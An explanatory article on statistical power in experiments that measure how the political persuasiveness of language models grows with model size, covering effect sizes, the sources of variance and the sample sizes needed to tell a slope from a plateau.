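# Statistical power for detecting slopes and inflections in AI persuasion experiments

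## What a persuasion scaling experiment measures

A persuasion scaling experiment is a survey experiment that tests whether larger language models change people's minds more than smaller ones do. Researchers have models of different sizes argue for the same political positions, in short written messages or in conversation. Each participant reads messages from or talks with one model, picked at random, and then reports how much they agree with the position. A model's persuasive effect is the difference between its participants' average agreement and that of people who saw no argument. Researchers plot these effects against model size to get a curve, which AI companies and governments care about mainly because it can help forecast how persuasive future models will be.

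Persuasion is harder to measure than a language model's maths ability, which can be tested on a computer, because it requires measuring the attitudes of real people. They cost money to recruit, and they differ from one another for many reasons unrelated to the message. The effects are only a few points on a 100-point scale, and researchers have only a few dozen suitable models to test. An experiment can therefore miss a real pattern, or produce data that fit a straight line and a curve about equally well. Researchers use statistical power analysis to work out in advance which patterns a study could detect.

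*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) reports the main experiment on written messages. The experiment ran online in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults, 24 language models and 720 AI-written messages.

### One participant's path

The participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They first gave their age, gender, education, ideology and party, answered three questions that tested political knowledge, and passed an attention check. The survey software then assigned each person one of ten policy positions with equal probability. The positions included abolition of the US electoral college, work requirements for Medicaid, assisted suicide for the terminally ill and tighter border restrictions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose positions from earlier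 research in which short messages had measurably moved opinion, and avoided issues on which supporters of either party were already near one end of the scale, since a message can do little to persuade a reader who already fully agrees.

A second draw determined what the participant read. Of all participants, 20% read nothing and formed the control group, 5% read one message by a human author, and 75% read one message by a language model. For this last group, the software picked one of four model size classes with equal odds, then a model within the class, then one of the three messages that model had written on the issue. Our participant might have read about 200 words against the electoral college by Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They then answered four questions about the electoral college on a scale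 from 0 to 100, guessed who had written the message, and read a debriefing.

The number of readers per model varied widely across the four size classes. The smallest class held 14 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The next held six, with 9 to 40 billion, and the top two held two each. Multiplying out the published odds gives roughly 350 readers for each small model, 810 for each medium one and 2,440 for each of the four largest, compared with about 5,200 people in the control group. Each small model wrote 30 messages, so a typical message from one of them had about a dozen readers.

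Of the 24 models, 22 were open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), each released in several sizes. Before further training, such models continue a text but follow instructions poorly, so the researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Without that step, a gap between a small and a large model might only have reflected the large one's better training. The other two were the leading commercial models of early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus, which the researchers had to use as released. Neither company had disclosed its model's size. The main analysis assumes both have 300 billion parameters, a deliberately low guess; unconfirmed estimates were about 1.7 trillion.

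### From answers to a detectable effect

A model's persuasive effect is the mean attitude among people who read its messages minus the mean attitude in the control group, in percentage points (pp). For example, if 800 people in a control group average 50 on the scale and 800 readers of one model's messages average 56, the estimated effect is 6 pp. The control group is needed because researchers can't observe how the readers would have answered had they read nothing.

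A different sample of 1,600 people would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error is how far sampling typically moves an estimate from the true value. It depends on the spread of individual answers and the number of people who answer. With 800 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in both, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/800 + 20²/800) = 1 pp. In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 1.96 pp.

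Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for people who run field experiments, calls it the ability to tell signal from noise. In the example, a true effect of 6 pp would come out significant practically every time, and a true effect of 1 pp only about 17% of the time. Somewhere in between lies the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would find with 80% power. Estimates scatter around the truth, and for four in five of them to clear the line at 1.96 standard errors the truth has to sit another 0.84 above it. That makes 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 pp in the example. The general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the same figure:

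minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √( σ² / (N × P × (1 − P)) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers (20), N is the total number of people (1,600), and P is the share of them in the treatment group (one half). The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many people.

The minimum detectable effect describes true effects, although people often read it as a threshold that an estimate has to reach. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains why this matters. In the example, an estimate of 2.2 pp would be significant even though it is below 2.8 pp. EGAP also warns that significant results from underpowered studies probably overstate the effect. If the true effect in the example is 1 pp, a significant estimate in the right direction must exceed 1.96 pp, which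 is nearly double the true effect.

These experiments measure a shift in attitude straight after an encounter that the researchers arranged, and a scaling curve applies only to the setting in which it was measured. Everyday exposure can work quite differently. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, and gave others a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealthy chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. The format matters too. In the 2024 experiment, no model's written messages did significantly better than the human ones, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that newer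 systems reliably beat expert persuaders, including world championship debaters, in conversation.

### Size on a logarithmic axis

The 24 models range from 70 million to 300 billion parameters, a factor of more than 4,000. On a linear axis, most of them would be crowded together at the left edge, so researchers use a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so 1 billion and 10 billion parameters are as far apart as 10 billion and 100 billion.

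The slope is the change in persuasive effect per unit of this axis. Hackenburg and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so one unit means multiplying size by about 2.7. A tenfold increase is 2.3 units, so their estimate of 1.26 pp per unit comes to about 2.9 pp per tenfold increase. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a later conversation experiment, reports the slope per tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a model with ten times the parameters that also trained on more text used more than ten times the compute. The slopes of the two experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

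### Slope, gap and bend

Researchers use such data to ask whether the effect rises with size across all models, whether two neighbouring sizes differ, and whether the curve bends anywhere, for instance by levelling off. These questions require quite different amounts of evidence, which we can show by extending the invented example to three models. They have 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and true effects of 3, 6 and 9 pp, with 800 readers each and the same scatter as before.

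The slope is the easiest to detect because its estimate uses the full range of model sizes. Its standard error is 0.5 pp per tenfold increase in size, one sixth of the true slope of 3 pp, so the study would almost always detect it.

The gap between the 10-billion and 100-billion-parameter models is also 3 percentage points, but its standard error is 1 point, which gives a power of about 85%.

A bend is the difference between two gains, the gain from 1 to 10 billion and the gain from 10 to 100 billion. The middle model enters both gains, so its sampling error counts double, and the standard error rises to 1.73 pp. Suppose the curve goes flat at 10 billion, with true effects of 3, 6 and 6 pp. The study would detect this bend only about 41% of the time, even though the gain falls from 3 pp to zero. Reaching 80% would take about 2,100 readers per model instead of 800.

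Whether the slope or the gap is harder to detect depends on the range of model sizes tested. Five models between 7 and 14 billion parameters, again with 800 readers each, would give only 17% power to detect the same slope, far less than the power to detect a gap between two models a factor of ten apart. If the two neighbouring models are 7 and 14 billion, the gap shrinks to 0.9 pp and the power to about 15%. With the same models and audiences, the bend is still the hardest to detect, because it is a change in slope and measuring it requires estimating the slope on both sides. Real models also differ in persuasiveness for reasons other than size, which the example leaves out, and these differences make each of these tasks harder.

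### The shapes a curve could have

A log-linear curve gains the same number of points with every tenfold increase in size, so it is a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In a simple power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the effect by the same factor, so a rising power law curves upward on the same axis. Power laws are the usual choice in research on how AI performance scales. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of that research, found some version of a power law in most of the papers it covered. Some power laws include a ceiling and flatten as they approach it.

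An S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses such a curve to describe the returns to a later stage of model training. Strictly speaking, only a curve of this kind has an inflection, the point where it stops bending upward and starts bending downward. "Bend" is a looser word for any change of slope. The position of the inflection depends on which S-shaped curve is used. According to *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems improve with experience, it falls at 50% of the final height in the symmetric version and near 37% or 63% in two asymmetric ones, and the candidate curves fitted the study's data almost equally well.

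Last, a plateau is a range where increasing size adds almost no persuasive effect. The curve may rise steadily and then flatten fairly sharply, much as in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which builds curves from power-law segments joined at "breaks".

With invented effects in percentage points, the shapes compare as follows.

| Shape | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
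| Log-linear | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Power law | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |
| S-shaped | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Rise, then plateau | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Up to 100 billion parameters, the log-linear curve and the power law differ by at most 1 pp, the example's standard error. The S-shaped curve differs from both for small models, agrees with them at 100 billion, and falls below them at 1 trillion, where the example has no measurements. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that a flat stretch is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the curve has reached its plateau or that its steep part has yet to begin.

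Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with a plateau, which is the much stronger claim that even the next tenfold increase in parameters will add almost nothing. In the log-linear row, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raises the effect by 3 pp, or a third of a point per billion added. The next 3 pp requires another 90 billion parameters, or a thirtieth of a point per billion. Returns per added parameter have fallen by nine tenths, although the curve is still straight on the logarithmic axis. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about a well-known chart of the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model, where the straight line against the logarithm of compute shows severe diminishing returns.

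Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) posted the 24-model experiment as a preprint in June 2024 under the title *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, while the published title refers to diminishing returns. The fitted slope and its confidence interval are the same in both versions. Both titles describe that line fairly, and neither implies a ceiling. In the preprint, the researchers nevertheless inferred from the diminishing returns that there may be an "imminent ceiling", which a log-linear curve cannot show by itself. They also cited the quality of the messages, since the two commercial models already wrote coherently, on topic and for the correct side every time, and so could not improve on those measures. They used more cautious wording in the published version ("may soon reach an effective ceiling") and added an exploratory comparison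 of curves, in which S-shaped ones fitted slightly better than the straight line.

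## How large the effects are and how much they vary

An experiment's power to distinguish a straight line from a plateau depends on how far a typical message moves people and how much that effect varies across readers, messages, issues and models. Political scientists have measured both for campaign ads and policy arguments, and their results are a useful check on the AI experiments.

### Average effects

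In a US presidential race, a single campaign ad moves voters very little. For *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran the same experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign. Each time, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched current ads for or against the candidates, while a control group watched a car insurance ad. Across 49 ads and 34,000 people, the average ad moved the intended vote by 0.7 pp, with a standard error of 0.7 pp, so the true average could well be zero. Ratings of the candidates moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant only because the study was so large.

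In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested their own ads through a company called Swayable. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race, by 1.2 pp in other races that year, and by 2.3 pp in the 2018 elections. The researchers included every experiment that met their criteria, whatever the result, so publication bias can't have inflated these averages, but they expect much smaller effects outside a survey.

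Arguments about policy tend to have larger effects. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) draws on randomised experiments that tested how information changes political opinions. In an early draft of the book, Coppock (2019) estimated that an op-ed, a video ad or a summary of a scientific finding usually has an effect of about 5 pp, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The two figures match only if answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, as they do for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. On a 0 to 100 scale, people also give answers in between, so the standard deviation is smaller and 5 points is more than a tenth of it.

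For the 24-model experiment, we can calculate the standard deviation from the fit statistics that Hackenburg and colleagues published. When researchers fit a curve to n people's answers by least squares, a common measure of fit called the AIC equals

AIC = n × (ln(2πσ²) + 1) + 2k

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers around the curve and k is the number of fitted quantities. For the log-linear curve, the AIC is 187,915, k is 3, and n is about 19,480 (75% of the participants). Solving for σ gives about 30 points. This pools all ten issues, so the spread within a single issue is on average somewhat smaller.

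The average effect in that experiment was 5.77 pp (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48) for a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters). This is close to Coppock's 5 pp, but it is about twice as large as Coppock's estimate when measured in standard deviations (a fifth compared with a tenth). Other experiments on AI-written arguments found similar or somewhat smaller effects. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured an average effect of 6.20 pp across four issues for generic messages by GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found effects between 2.5 and 4 pp when GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom.

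Hackenburg and colleagues found the highest average effect, 9.4 pp, for conversations in the three UK experiments of 2024 and 2025, which had 76,977 participants. The country, issues and models all differed from those in the 24-model experiment, so comparing the two averages doesn't show how much conversation itself adds. Within the UK experiments, GPT-4o was 2.94 pp (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 pp (52%) more persuasive. Dividing these gains by the percentages gives an effect of about 7 pp for the static messages, not far above the 5.77 pp in the 24-model experiment.

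Part of the effect fades with time. Coppock reports in a draft that a third to a half remains after ten days. In the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

### Differences between people

People differ far more in their opinions than in how they respond to an argument. One experiment in Coppock's draft used an op-ed in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. In the control group of an online sample, Republicans and Democrats differed by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Among policy professionals, such as congressional staffers and journalists, the gap was closer to 2.5 points. In both samples, the op-ed moved supporters of both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

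This is what Coppock means by persuasion in parallel. An effect of 3 pp among Democrats and 5 pp among Republicans would still count as parallel, because a difference of that size rarely matters in politics. It matters more in a scaling experiment, since at the slope in the 24-model experiment, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to gain 2 pp. The evidence also concerns group averages, so two groups with equal average effects could still contain individuals who react quite differently.

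In the ad experiments, Coppock and colleagues also found no clear difference in average response between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between voters in battleground states and voters elsewhere. Democrats responded more strongly to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ads, but Republicans did not respond more strongly to pro-Republican ones.

Tailoring also tests whether different kinds of people need different arguments, because if they do, a model that knows its reader should persuade better. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, such as age and party. Its tailored messages moved attitudes by 4.83 pp, compared with 6.20 pp for the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that GPT-4 may have tailored badly, which weakens this evidence. Later attempts used better methods, including a model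 trained to pick the reply most likely to persuade a particular person. Across all the methods in the UK experiments, personalisation added 0.43 pp, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

Prior opinion on the issue makes a much bigger difference. UK participants who initially disagreed with the position moved by 15.2 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all participants. This may be partly because people who already agree have little room left on the scale. Hackenburg and Margetts saw something similar with renewable energy, where support was already very high and GPT-4's generic message added only about 1 pp.

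Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of readers, so differences between people do little to bias a comparison of models. An unrepresentative sample also matters less here than in a study of absolute effects. Participants in the 24-model experiment leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if such people are easier to persuade, all the effects are most likely too high by a similar amount, which would leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

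### Differences between messages, issues and models

Coppock and colleagues also concluded that effectiveness does not vary greatly from one ad to another. This is fair in absolute terms, since they estimate that the true effects on vote choice have a standard deviation of 2 pp. But that is nearly three times the average effect, and the experiments were poorly suited to detecting variation of this size. With 1,000 people split equally between four groups and an evenly divided vote, the standard error of one ad's effect is √(0.25/250 + 0.25/250), or 4.5 pp, before adjusting for party and other characteristics. It isn't surprising that a test for differences between ads fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

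Hewitt and colleagues, again including Coppock, had a larger archive and could measure the variation more precisely. The standard deviation of the true effects was 1.5 pp in 2018, and 0.5 pp and 0.3 pp in the two groups of 2020 races. These standard deviations are small in points but about half the average effect, so an ad that is 50% better or worse than average is not unusual.

The 24-model experiment goes further, because it separates the variation between messages, issues and models. Hackenburg and colleagues used a meta-regression, a regression in which each data point is the estimated effect of one message and more precise estimates count for more. In simplified form, it describes the true effect of a message, in percentage points, as

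effect = 5.77 + issue + (1.26 + issue slope) × x + model + message

Here x is the natural logarithm of the model's size, set to zero at the average size. The terms written in words are random effects. Each issue, model and message deviates from the average by its own amount, and the regression summarises each group of deviations by its standard deviation, τ.

| What varies | τ | 95% interval | Number in the experiment |
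|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3.42 pp | 2.86 to 3.98 | 720 |
| Issues | 2.32 pp | 1.21 to 4.41 | 10 |
| Models, after accounting for size | 0.98 pp | 0.11 to 1.77 | 24 |
| Slope, from issue to issue | 0.87 pp per unit of natural log | 0.52 to 1.56 | 10 |

These numbers describe true effects, which vary much less than the estimates do. Messages from the small models typically had only a dozen readers each. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, sampling alone gives the estimate for such a message a standard deviation of 30/√12, or about 8.7 pp. Adding true differences with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp raises the total only to √(8.7² + 3.42²), or about 9.3 pp. The meta-regression estimates the variance of the true effects by subtracting the expected sampling variance from the total variance.

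**Messages.** Effects vary most between messages by the same model on the same issue. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, 95% of messages by an average model on an average issue have true effects between about −0.9 and 12.5 pp, and around one in twenty has no effect or moves readers in the wrong direction. This range is much wider than the confidence interval of 4.07 to 7.48 pp, which only reflects uncertainty about the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) note in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that people sometimes confuse the two. The standard deviation of 3.42 pp is 59% of the average effect of 5.77 pp, so the AI messages vary about as much relative to their average as the campaign ads did.

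**Issues.** The average effect varies between issues, with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp. The interval for this estimate is wide because the experiment covered only ten issues. The variation across all political issues is probably larger, since the researchers picked issues on which people were known to be persuadable. Hackenburg and Margetts tested four issues, and the effects of GPT-4's generic messages ranged from 1.07 pp on renewable energy to 11.94 pp on sanctions against China. The standard deviation of those four estimates is about 4.5 pp, which includes sampling error and is slightly above the top of the interval in the table.

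Most of this variation cancels out in a comparison of models, because every model wrote about the same ten issues and an easy issue raised all of their scores.

The benefit of model size also depends on the issue. The slope's standard deviation across issues, 0.87, converts to 2.0 pp per tenfold increase in size, against an average slope of 2.9 pp. If slopes are normally distributed, 95% of issues would have slopes between about −1.0 and 6.8 pp, and larger models would be less persuasive than smaller ones on roughly 7% of issues. Averaging over ten issues doesn't cancel this variation, which limits how precisely researchers can estimate the slope for politics in general. Size may also have helped most on the issues where messages worked best, but the estimated correlation of 0.35 has an interval from −0.43 to 0.86, so it could be positive or negative.

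The smallest standard deviation, 0.98 pp, measures how far a typical model's effect is above or below the one the fitted line predicts from its parameter count. It excludes differences due to model size. The fitted line rises by about 10.5 pp from 70 million to 300 billion parameters (8.4 natural log units), which is more than the typical difference between two messages.

Between models of similar size, however, the gain is small compared with the other sources of variation. Doubling the number of parameters adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 pp, which is roughly a quarter of the standard deviation between messages. Even a tenfold increase adds less than one such standard deviation. Averaging 30 messages per model reduces the chance variation in each model's score to 3.42/√30, or 0.6 pp, which is still two thirds of the gain from doubling. Models also differ in persuasiveness for reasons other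 than size. A model 0.98 pp above the line is as persuasive as an ordinary model a little over twice its size. At the upper end of the interval, 1.77 pp, the deviation would match the effect of a fourfold difference in size, and at the lower end it would match almost no difference.

The 22 open-weight models were probably also more alike than models in general use because they received the same instruction training. Commercial developers train their models in different ways, and in the UK experiments two releases of GPT-4o differed by about 3 percentage points although they were thought to be the same size.

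### Where the differences are large

Some methods of persuasion work better than others, even if people respond alike to each one. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A prompt to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on two well-known techniques, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the basic one. The researchers then used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations whose combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation were predicted to be most persuasive. These moved attitudes by 15.9 pp, 69% more than the average condition. The prediction for each conversation didn't use that conversation's outcome, so the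 high figure is not just the result of selecting lucky cases, but it describes the top of the range.

Experiments have produced different results on whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for six-turn conversations with GPT-4, or for tailored messages, in two studies with about 1,800 people each. They describe their design as well powered for differences of 2 pp or more. In the UK experiments, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message. Because the effects in Argyle and colleagues' studies were only 2.5 to 4 pp, the same relative advantage there would be a difference of 1.0 to 1.6 pp, too small to detect reliably. Their result is therefore compatible with the UK finding, and the UK experiments are much stronger evidence because they are larger.

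Researchers can keep the prompt and the format the same for every model, so these differences need not distort a scaling curve. The wording of individual messages is harder to control. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, wrote 336 arguments for a UK experiment, one for each combination of 14 rhetorical techniques, 12 issues and two sides. Participants saw the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive one. On average, appeals to authority did well and personal attacks and metaphors did badly. But individual arguments differed much more than techniques did, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments.

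People can judge an argument persuasive without being persuaded by it, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with different people. The earlier judgements strongly predicted how much each argument changed attitudes, and the effects again varied widely between issues. These results contradict a strong claim that all messages work about equally well, but fit the 24-model results, in which messages and issues are the two largest components.

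Other research has had little success in predicting which messages will work. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices such as telling a story or stressing gains instead of losses. In the median case, the better option had an advantage of r = 0.10, a correlation equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations. They call this small, which is reasonable for someone designing a message, but on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points it would be roughly 6 pp, as much as the whole effect of a typical AI message. The conversion is rough because the studies range well beyond politics. The advantage was also unreliable, since the range of plausible results for a new study included cases where the usually better option did worse. Hewitt and colleagues compared features of campaign ads, such as tone and messenger, across three sets of elections.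 In 38 of 39 comparisons, the direction or statistical significance of the result changed between sets.

In the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. None of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. The only significant predictor was basic competence, meaning coherent, on-topic messages for the assigned side. Once models reach that level, researchers have no obvious way to adjust for an unusually persuasive or unpersuasive message, so they have to average over many messages.

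## Participants needed to separate two neighbouring model sizes

Developers often release a family of models in which each size is about twice the one before. Qwen1.5, for example, has versions with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, among others. To test whether one such step makes a model more persuasive, researchers compare the final attitudes of two groups, each of which read text from, or talked with, one of the models. Each model's effect is its group's mean minus the same control mean, so the control mean cancels and the difference between the two effects is the difference between the two groups' means.

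The number of people required follows from the standard error. If each group has n people and answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). A study has 80% power when the true difference, δ, is 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives n = 15.7 × σ²/δ², because 2 × 2.8² is 15.7. One more term allows for what researchers know about participants beforehand:

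n = 15.7 × σ² × (1 − R²) / δ²

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that this earlier information predicts. The best predictor is usually the participant's answer to the same question before reading the message. Someone firmly against abolishing the electoral college will probably still be against it afterwards, whichever model wrote the message. A regression that includes the first answer removes this predictable variation, leaving σ²(1 − R²) as noise. If first and final answers correlate at 0.7, R² is 0.49 and the study needs about half as many people.

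### Values for the formula

The fit statistics of the 24-model experiment gave a σ of about 30 points, assuming that the fit used the 75% of participants who read an AI message. We can check this assumption with the BIC, which was also published. It differs from the AIC only in its penalty for complexity, so BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2), where k is the number of fitted quantities and n is the number of people in the fit. For the log-linear curve (k = 3), the values Hackenburg and colleagues report differ by 23.63, which gives an n of about 19,470. For the log-logistic curve (k = 4), they differ by 31.52, which gives about 19,540. Both are very close to 19,487, which is 75% of 25,982. Using n = 19,487 gives a σ of 30.1 points.

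The 24-model experiment measured attitudes only after the message. Its regressions adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which usually predict a participant's answer much less accurately than an earlier answer to the same question does. The UK conversation experiments measured attitudes both before and after the conversation.

A later UK experiment shows how much the first answer can help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) varied what 1,500 adults learned about a persuasive chatbot before talking with it about one of 60 policies. Final attitudes had a standard deviation of 27 points, and the confidence interval for the difference between two of the groups implies a standard error of 1.24 pp. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an R² of about 0.48, so an R² of 0.5 is realistic for this kind of experiment.

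Anthropic used before-and-after ratings in a 2024 study and warned that people may be reluctant to move far from their first answer. This reluctance would shrink both the effects and the differences between models. Because n is inversely proportional to δ², a 29% reduction in δ would cancel the gain from an R² of 0.5.

The expected gap, δ, comes from the slopes estimated in the two main experiments. The table applies the formula to four gaps, with σ = 30.

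| Difference between the two models | Expected gap | People per model, R² = 0 | People per model, R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the parameters, written message | 0.87 pp | 18,700 | 9,300 |
| Ten times the parameters, written message | 2.9 pp | 1,700 | 840 |
| Twice the training compute, conversation | 0.48 pp | 61,000 | 31,000 |
| Ten times the training compute, conversation | 1.59 pp | 5,600 | 2,800 |

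These numbers are calculated from the slopes, so any uncertainty in the slopes carries over to them. With a standard deviation of 27 points instead of 30, every number would be about a fifth lower. A doubling would still take about eleven times as many people as a tenfold increase, because the gap it produces is less than a third as large.

The gap also depends on the issue. In the preprint of the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues give a hypothetical case where doubling model size adds 1 pp on issues where messages work well and 0.5 pp on issues where they work badly. At σ = 30, detecting the 1 pp gain would take about 14,000 people per model and detecting the 0.5 pp gain about 57,000, counting only people assigned to that kind of issue.

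### What the 24-model experiment could separate

In the 24-model experiment, the number of readers per model depended on the model's size class. The next table shows the smallest true gap between two models in the same class that the experiment would detect with 80% power, counting only variation between readers. The last column uses the average slope to convert this gap into a difference in model size.

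| Class | Readers per model | Smallest detectable gap | Difference in size that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million to 7 billion parameters | 350 | 6.4 pp | about 160 times |
| 9 to 40 billion | 810 | 4.2 pp | about 27 times |
| Four largest models | 2,440 | 2.4 pp | about 7 times |

The smallest class spans a factor of 100 in model size, so even its smallest and largest models are too close together to separate with 80% power. In the medium class, the largest model has less than five times the parameters of the smallest.

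Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-14B are a typical pair of neighbours. They belong to the same family, had the same instruction training, and differ in size by a factor of two. The 7B model is in the small class and the 14B model is in the medium class, so the standard error of their difference is 30 × √(1/350 + 1/810), or about 1.9 pp. The expected gap is 0.87 pp, less than half the standard error.

The power of this comparison is about 7%. A test of two identical models would give a significant result 5% of the time, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a doubling in size from no difference. The smaller model also has about a one-in-three chance of scoring higher. An estimate would have to exceed 3.8 pp, more than four times the true gap, to be significant, and about one in nine significant results would wrongly show the smaller model to be more persuasive.

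The order of neighbouring points on the published curve therefore carries little information. A 14-billion-parameter model scoring below the 7-billion one is weak evidence that scaling has stalled, and the opposite order would be equally weak evidence of progress.

Hackenburg and colleagues designed the experiment to estimate a slope across all 24 models, which needs far fewer people than separating two neighbouring sizes. Giving each model the 18,700 readers required to detect a doubling would have taken about 450,000 people, 17 times as many as took part.

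### What more participants cannot fix

Each model wrote only 30 messages, and by chance some of these sets will be more persuasive than the model's usual messages. The calculations so far ignore this variation. More readers would measure the persuasiveness of those 30 messages more precisely, but they wouldn't show how persuasive the model's other messages would be.

This luck alone gives a model's average over 30 messages a standard error of about 0.6 pp. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.88 pp, which is as large as the expected gap from a doubling. Even with unlimited readers, a comparison of two neighbouring models would therefore have a power of only about 17%.

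The same formula gives the number of messages required, with the standard deviation between messages (3.42 pp) in place of σ. A gap of 0.87 pp requires 15.7 × 3.42²/0.87² ≈ 240 messages per model, even with unlimited readers. A tenfold difference in size requires only about 22, so 30 messages were enough for that comparison if there were many readers.

In practice, researchers have to limit both sources of error at once. With 480 messages per model, they would need about 37,700 readers per model, twice the minimum of each. If every reader got a newly written message, about 18,900 readers per model would be enough, only slightly more than the 18,700 in the table. Language models write messages at almost no cost, so researchers comparing models have little reason to show many people the same one. Conversation experiments avoid the problem because the model writes a new text for each participant.

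Models also differ in persuasiveness for reasons other than size, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.98 pp, and adding readers or messages doesn't reduce this variation. The true gap between two models that differ in size by a factor of two therefore varies around the expected 0.87 pp with a standard deviation of 0.98 × √2, or 1.4 pp. If these deviations follow a normal distribution, the larger model is truly less persuasive in about a quarter of such pairs, compared with only about 2% of pairs that differ by a factor of ten. Two models from the same family may be more alike than this, but the published estimate doesn't separate families.

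In a direct comparison in the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.76 pp and GPT-4.5 by 10.51 pp. They had enough participants to detect this 1.25 pp gap (p = 0.004). The implied standard error is about 0.43 pp, half that of a comparison between two of the largest models in the 24-model experiment. GPT-4.5 was less persuasive even though it probably used more than five times as much training compute. But OpenAI also gave the two models different further training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

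### The comparison with Claude 3 Opus

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared individual models that were much further apart in size. They tested every model in the 24-model experiment against Claude 3 Opus, which had the higher estimate of the two commercial models. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4-Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and they present this as an example of diminishing returns. They also found Llama-2-13B "similarly persuasive".

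How surprising this is depends on how likely a significant result would be if the log-linear curve were exactly right. Claude 3 Opus, assumed to have 300 billion parameters, is 43 times as large as Qwen1.5-7B, so the curve predicts a gap of 1.26 × ln 43, or 4.7 pp, about four fifths of the average model's whole effect. The standard error depends on which sources of variation the test allows for.

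| Sources of variation | Standard error | Power to detect 4.7 pp |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1.7 pp | 79% |
| Readers and messages | 1.9 pp | 69% |
| Readers, messages and differences between models unrelated to size | 2.4 pp | 51% |

The second row applies to the question of whether these two models differ, and the third to whether their difference in size makes one more persuasive. In both cases, a non-significant result was quite likely even if persuasiveness rose steadily up to 300 billion parameters. For Llama-2-13B, the corresponding figures are 75% and 49%.

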